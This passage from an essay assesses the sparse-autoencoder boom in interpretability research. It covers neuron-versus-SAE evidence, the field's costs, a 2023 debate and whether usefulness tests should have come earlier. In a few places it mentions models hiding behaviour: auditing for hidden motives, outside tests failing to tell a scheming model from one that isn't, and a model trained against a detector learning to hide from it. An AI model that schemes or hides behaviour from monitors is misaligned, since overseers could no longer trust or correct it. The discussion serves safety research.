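Comparison with random text is an easy test, much like the one in SAEBench. Tigges and colleagues also included random-direction baselines, which matter more here. If the same agents could describe an arbitrary direction in activation space equally well, their success with neurons would be weak evidence of how the model organises its computation. This is a real possibility, because randomised SAEs had performed almost as well as trained ones on automated interpretation. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to test all their findings against explicit alternatives of this kind.

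Arora and colleagues, at the non-profit Transluce, offer independent support. Arora and Wu had earlier led AxBench, in which SAEs did badly at steering. In the neuron paper, Arora and colleagues found that earlier circuit studies had tested neurons unfairly. A block of neurons computes activations h, then mixes them into an output, m = W_down h. The earlier studies had compared SAE latents with the coordinates of m, which are not neurons and have no special meaning.

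The team tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They kept the most influential units, set the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the preference remained. Circuits made from h were about one hundredth the size of circuits made from m. With a better estimate of each unit's influence, neurons matched SAEs, and about 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, but the team also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state capital.

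Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fired on seemingly unrelated prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it promoted the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

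*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports more modest practical results for neurons. Like SAEs, they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviour, without requiring anyone to train a dictionary.

### Objections

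*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) criticizes Tigges and colleagues mainly for measuring sparsity in only one model. inneratom-ai measured it in 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of the largest model's 62 layers, whereas fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a person would have to read many more neurons than latents.

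The original 7.8% also left out a block of neurons that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. None of this shows that individual neurons are hard to understand, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim.

A second objection concerns the text used for testing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, and proposes tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. Earlier evidence from InceptionV1 also favours SAEs. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), an SAE found curve detectors missing among the early neurons and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Cammarata's results on later layers don't explain these early-layer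 findings.

Companies also have an interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* links Cammarata's work to talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

### What would show a mistaken diagnosis

Readable neurons in a 2026 model wouldn't show that researchers were wrong in 2023, because Bricken's team scored the median neuron at zero in a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Someone could test that diagnosis by re-examining the same model with current tools. If its neurons turned out to be readable, the diagnosis was mistaken; otherwise, researchers may have been right about that model but wrong to generalise to larger ones.

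A fair test on current models would have judges score neurons, SAE latents and random directions on the same text, including weak activations, without knowing which was which. Neurons would need to clearly beat random directions and at least match the latents. The test could also check Gao's report that Cammarata found SAE features to be several times broader than neurons.

Superposition could also exist in one part of a model but not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not among neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, each writing its own vector into a residual stream of about 5,400 dimensions, so those vectors must overlap. SAEs for the residual stream could then be justified even if neurons were readable all along, although the neurons' own vectors would already provide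 a dictionary for part of what the stream contains. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can respond to several things without any superposition, so finding neurons that do was never proof of it.

### What remains

| Legacy of the boom | Would it probably exist without the boom? |
|---|---|
| Open dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope | No, because they have little use outside SAE research |
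| SAELens and Neuronpedia | SAELens no, but probably some browser for neurons |
| Automated interpretation | Yes, since OpenAI first built it for neurons |
| Transcoders | Perhaps later, since they adapt the SAE |
| Stronger baselines and random controls | Partly, but disputes about SAEs prompted many of them |
| People trained in interpretability | Many of them, with different specialities |

Researchers still use much of what the effort left behind. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes replacing the attention and neuron blocks of GPT-2 with transcoders, including versions that explain which tokens attend to which. Arora and colleagues took their SAEs from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope and built on code from earlier SAE research, so the boom's tools made it easier to test neurons against SAEs.

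Researchers also took their skills to other projects. Sharkey and Gao now lead two of the alternatives to SAEs, Kantamneni went from testing SAEs to working on natural language autoencoders, and Conmy moved mostly to safety work outside interpretability.

### Three kinds of cost

The best-documented cost is the effort spent. At an assumed $20,000 per researcher-month, it comes to $8 million to $40 million before computing costs. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions tens of millions of dollars going into the field, but doesn't give a source or separate SAEs from other interpretability work. The net cost is lower than the total because some of the tools and training kept their value.

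The evidence for delay is mixed. It is strongest for practical comparisons, because Google DeepMind's team said it could have learned much faster by running them. Circuit researchers could also have switched from m to h as soon as they had a benchmark. But the wider study of neurons relies on AI agents that didn't exist in 2023, when automated descriptions worked for very few neurons. Any delay to weight decomposition or sparse training is conjecture.

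The field's concentration on one assumption is also well documented. SAEs featured in 31% of the research outputs from one MATS cohort, and Shone and Dunlap observe that few of today's interpretability tools use neurons. Still, Tigges and colleagues cite work by researchers who kept studying neurons throughout. If the neuron results hold up, the concentration may have been the largest of the three harms, because the field spent years building substitutes for units it could have studied directly.

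## Was it reasonable to commit before testing usefulness?

In December 2023, two months after "Towards Monosemanticity", Neel Nanda, one of the boom's leading advocates, publicly agreed that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability itself. He was debating Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Most of the boom came after that debate. Whether it was reasonable to go ahead depends on what people knew then, what they could have found out, and how hard it would have been to find out.

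### Warnings on record

Greenblatt thought the field was a reasonable bet for some resources. He was willing to support work that performed worse than other methods for a while, as long as researchers eventually compared them. Shlegeris wanted people either to do something immediately useful with interpretability or to test whether the most ambitious hopes for it were realistic. He advised against scaling mediocre results to bigger models. Four months later, Google DeepMind's team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

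In the same debate, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggested checking whether neurons related to deception and murder fire when a model answers an innocent question. Greenblatt said that training a probe would work better. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, but said he would trust an SAE latent somewhat more if he could find one.

Sam Marks gave a better argument for SAEs in the comments. Suppose a model represents both "this is true" and "people believe this", and the two agree on every example that researchers can label. A probe might learn either one, but someone inspecting the model's features might be able to tell them apart. Greenblatt doubted this. He expected to find perhaps 30,000 features that all looked somewhat like truth, and saw no reason why picking one of them would work better than training a probe. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested a simpler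 version of Marks's idea, without human inspection, and the probe performed better.

Greenblatt also roughly calculated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than about 98% of its performance, measured against a crude word-frequency model, describes a model no better than GPT-3.5. Such an explanation may leave out whatever makes GPT-4 dangerous. Nanda called this a compelling point. Six months later, GPT-4 performed noticeably worse with OpenAI's largest SAE inserted, even though the SAE scored high on an easier version of this measure.

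The most popular comment came from Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, who imagined a model that draws animals using fifty variables, such as furriness and tail length. An SAE trained on it might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", although the drawing part of the model never uses those concepts. Another commenter replied that language models do many different tasks but only a few at a time, so sparse latents should suit them better. Bushnaq had himself defended interpretability that September in a public debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023).

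His opponent there was Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. In August, Segerie (2023) had argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that almost anything people wanted to do with interpretability was probably better done without it. Greenblatt thought the post overgeneralised, but had dropped plans to write a similar one because of it.

Stephen Casper spent much of 2023 arguing that engineers should judge interpretability tools by whether they solve practical problems. On 5 May 2024, he made ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. He was most confident, at 99%, that people would look at the text that activates some latents and judge whether it seemed coherent. When the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet came out, Casper (2024) praised its experiments in *EIS XIII* but wrote that it had fallen short of his expectations. He also began to worry that Anthropic's approach was closer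 to "safety washing" than to practical safety work.

According to the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, only the first three accomplishments on the list were in the paper. The market resolved to "no", though eight out of ten was a demanding threshold. A commenter on *EIS XIII* defended Anthropic, arguing that independent researchers could run some of the other experiments but not the scaling one. That is a fair division of labour, but it works only if someone runs those other experiments.

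None of these critics had shown that SAEs would fail, and a field can't stop work every time someone objects. But the critics had proposed the right comparison, and in a December 2025 essay the Google DeepMind team thanks Shlegeris, Greenblatt, Casper and Marks, among others, for making the essay's points earlier.

### The case for exploring first

In late 2023 SAEs were a few months old, and a young method rarely beats tools that people have refined for years. The possible gain was also very large, since a readable version of any activation would have made most other interpretability work easier. A gain that large can be worth pursuing even if the attempt will probably fail. Nanda thought of the field in roughly these terms. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda had moved from expecting a low chance of an incredibly big deal to expecting a high chance of a medium one.

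Researchers also often can't say in advance what a discovery will be good for. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, lists several cases in which interpretability later improved AI systems. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a classifier relied on, and used it to find what was then the world's best classifier.

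*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a reply to Google DeepMind's essay, made the most appealing version of this case. In 1609, Galileo built a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found the moons of Jupiter. David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab, thinks AI gives people a similar chance to ask what thinking is, and that they should take it even without a practical reason.

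A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to shed light on the great scientific dispute of his time. Bau agreed and edited the essay. The story is also an awkward precedent for the SAE boom, because Galileo's telescope had already proved useful on ships and produced striking observations almost at once. Much of the SAE work of 2024 was more like grinding better lenses without checking whether anyone could see further with them. But Bau was defending curiosity about models in general, not that work.

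Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that undirected research might well produce the most important insights and that some part of the field should do it, though their own team disagreed about how much of it to do. But they worried that researchers already find such work the most attractive, so the next person to join the field would probably do more good with something practical.

### Should short-term tasks decide?

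Some people reject practical tasks as the standard. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what a program is doing at each step and may reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. He compares testing a model only from the outside, or with partial tools, to inserting print statements, from which the programmer learns a little on each run. Such testing may never distinguish a model that is scheming from one that isn't.

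A commenter on Gao's essay argued that if a company uses a partial tool to detect bad behaviour and then trains against what it detects, the model may learn to hide the behaviour from the tool. The commenter added that full understanding should be harder to evade and would let developers find and fix the cause.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related complaint about baselines. Interpretability methods have overhead that simpler methods don't, so researchers who keep only what beats the baseline will favor methods that score well, which may not be the ones that produce understanding. The reader who invoked Newton and Darwin against DeepMind's essay, whom others in the thread called Richard, counted mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He feared that a generation of researchers was giving up on fundamental science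 before it knew what it was giving up. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

These are good reasons not to judge a research programme by a single benchmark. They are a weaker defence of what the field did in 2024, because Gao also wants ambitious work to be measured. One test he proposes is to use each feature's description to predict its activity, put the predicted activity back into the model, and check that the model still works as well as before. This is far stricter than comparing sparsity with reconstruction error. Gao reports that every existing interpretability technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now and should value rigour more. A better reconstruction score therefore didn't show much about an SAE by Gao's standard either.

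Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that research is about making big bets with big payoffs. That is a reason for some researchers to make this bet, but it doesn't establish how many should.

### Was the retreat an overcorrection?

Researchers may have abandoned SAEs too quickly, even if they also adopted them on thin evidence. agarriga argues that finding the concepts a model uses is the only way to fully understand its reasoning, and that researchers still have plenty of designs to try. For example, an SAE might use earlier tokens to decide which latents to activate, or use reinforcement learning to learn which latents to sample. Concepts also might not be single directions, and SAEs built on a better theory of how models represent concepts could start working.

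Kantamneni and colleagues, who reported negative results, wrote that they could not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. The notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a rap song about an imaginary feud between SAE advocates and researchers who prefer causal methods, suggest that interpretability researchers worry too much about minor setbacks.

But in early 2024 the field already had a list of designs that might work, and the designs it tried after that improved reconstruction much more than usefulness. The retreat was also less complete than agarriga's account suggests. The number of academic papers kept increasing, and Anthropic was still using SAEs in its audits in 2026. "Overcorrection" seems to describe what some people say about SAEs better than what the whole field did.

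### When testing first pays

The disagreement becomes clearer with a simple calculation. Suppose a field is about to put a lot of effort into a method and could first test whether the method is useful. Testing first pays if

(1 − p) · d · S > c + p · f · V

with S, c and V all measured in researcher-months:

- p is the chance that the method is useful.
- d is the chance that the test exposes the method if it isn't useful.
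- S is the effort saved by stopping.
- c is the cost of the test.
- f is the chance that the field wrongly abandons the method if it is useful.
- V is the value lost in that case, after subtracting the effort saved.

The left side is the effort the test is expected to save, and the right side is the expected loss from running it, including the risk of giving up on a good method. The table shows two cases with invented numbers. For scale, 15 researcher-months is enough for three projects the size of Farrell and Lau's work on unlearning, and 200 researcher-months is half the low estimate for the whole boom.

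| | A modest tool | A transformative tool |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| V | 300 | 5,000 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S | 200 | 200 |
| c | 15 | 15 |
| f | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected saving | 0.6 × 0.5 × 200 = 60 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 200 = 90 |
| Expected cost | 15 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 300 = 39 | 15 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 115 |
| Test first? | Yes | No |

Although the transformative tool is less likely to work, testing it first is a mistake, because even a small risk of wrongly discarding something so valuable is a serious one. Someone who saw SAEs this way in 2023 could reasonably have delayed testing them.

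That conclusion is fragile, however, because it depends on f, the chance that people give up on a good method. The resources the test requires hardly matter. In the first case, testing is worthwhile if f is below about 0.38. In the second, it is worthwhile if f is below 0.15, so a field that reads its results carefully should test even a method that is unlikely to work.

The calculation also assumes that a field either carries on or stops. A field might instead keep a quarter of the effort going after a failed test, and the remaining researchers might still rescue a transformative method half the time. The expected saving in the second case would then fall to 67.5 and the expected loss to 65, so testing first would be just worthwhile. The fear of abandoning a promising idea is therefore mainly a reason to cut back after bad results, as Google DeepMind did in 2025, rather than to avoid testing.

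### Could the tests have come sooner?

Google DeepMind thinks exploring SAEs was fine, but that its team should have measured progress on practical tasks much earlier. The exact tests run in 2025 were not possible in early 2024, because the experiments on harmful requests and on the 113 labelled data sets used Gemma 2 and the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which came out that summer. The small models that had public SAEs before then would have been poor subjects for a test about harmful intent.

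Simpler tests were possible. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues could have compared SAEs with an ordinary linear probe just by adding one to their tests on labelled data. Some baselines had been tested even earlier. In the discussion of DeepMind's March 2025 post, a former MATS scholar recalled that their team had compared several ways of finding directions in 2023, and that difference-in-means worked very well for both detection and steering. The team left out SAEs because they were just emerging, and the results ended up in a single figure of a longer paper. Someone could have added SAEs to that comparison once public dictionaries appeared, in December 2023 or February 2024.

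An early test might not have changed anyone's mind, because the first ones favoured SAEs. Nanda (2024) reported in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* that he and Arthur Conmy had found a single latent for anger in GPT-2 XL that steered the model better than an existing anger vector. That spring, Marks and co-workers used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when guessing professions, without any data that isolated gender. Someone showed only later that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Even Subhash and Josh described their 2025 probing results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

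In the calculation, d was low for quick tests because their baselines were weak. A few such tests in early 2024 might have encouraged the field to invest even more. A good test needed a carefully developed baseline, which takes longer, but 15 or even 30 researcher-months would still have been a small part of the total research effort.

If SAEs had clearly failed an early test, researchers could also have replied that the method was immature. Suppression and dead latents were real faults, and researchers were fixing them. But later evidence suggests that an early failure at detection would have predicted how later designs performed, because Kantamneni and colleagues found newer SAE designs hardly better at it than the oldest. Nobody could have known this in advance, but a team that repeated one practical test with every new design would have noticed the lack of improvement during 2024, with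 little extra work after the first test.

SAEs later did best at discovering unexpected things, which detection tests could not have measured. If researchers had rejected the whole method because of poor detection results, they would have wrongly abandoned something useful. This is the best argument against early testing, but it also supports including a discovery task among the tests. The auditing game with a hidden motive was such a task, but it came only in 2025.

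The criticism is much stronger for the second half of 2024 than for the first. In January, SAEs had barely been tried on anything larger than one-layer models, so finding out whether they worked at all on larger ones was a sensible next step. By the end of July, they had worked on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, five of the known defects were public, and free dictionaries were available for a modern model. Researchers then had the means and good reason to run demanding tests, and several groups did. But much of the effort still went into reconstruction, and the team that had led the work did not publish its own test until March 2025.

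### Sensible choices, lopsided total

When sceptical papers appeared in early 2025, an outsider posted a question on LessWrong titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* The title refers to a study that found "brain activity" in a dead fish. The outsider estimated that SAEs made up half of mechanistic interpretability and doubted that so many talented people had gone wrong. One reply was that maybe they had, but not for the reasons in the new papers.

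Many of the people who worked on SAEs followed the judgement of a few others, so their number is weaker evidence that the method was promising than if they had judged it independently. Nanda or Conmy co-wrote most of the SAE work from one MATS cohort, and agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. In the 2023 debate, Nanda hoped to come away with projects for his "new army of MATS scholars".

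Each researcher could still have made a reasonable choice. A newcomer with a few months to work on SAEs got an experienced mentor, free tools, an interested audience and a good chance of a publishable result. Running a demanding comparison was less attractive. In the first invented case above, a researcher who planned to spend six months on SAEs could expect a test to save 0.6 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.8 months, so a test that took five months wasn't worth running. For the field as a whole, the expected saving was up to 60 months of researchers' time. Most of that benefit would have gone to other people, so each researcher had reason to leave the test to someone else.

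This is a much weaker excuse for the leading teams. Seven people who plan to work on SAEs for a year would commit 84 researcher-months. By the same formula, a good test would save them about 25 of those months, ignoring the risk of wrongly giving up. The teams that set the agenda also influenced dozens of scholars, so they would have received more of the benefit than anyone else.

Even a team with good reason to believe in SAEs had less reason to want every other team working on them. The tenth group to design a sparser SAE adds less than the second, and if the assumption they share is wrong, all ten fail. The arguments for exploration also favor variety, since researchers who follow their own curiosity should end up working on different things. One commenter on Gao's essay was pleased that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had begun to pursue different approaches and hoped that interpretability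 would keep diversifying.

On the evidence available at the time, it was reasonable to try SAEs but not to devote so much of the field to them before anyone had tested them properly. Fifteen researcher-months of testing would have been less than 4% of even the low estimate of the effort the field put into SAEs, and Greenblatt had suggested the basic comparison before most of that work began.
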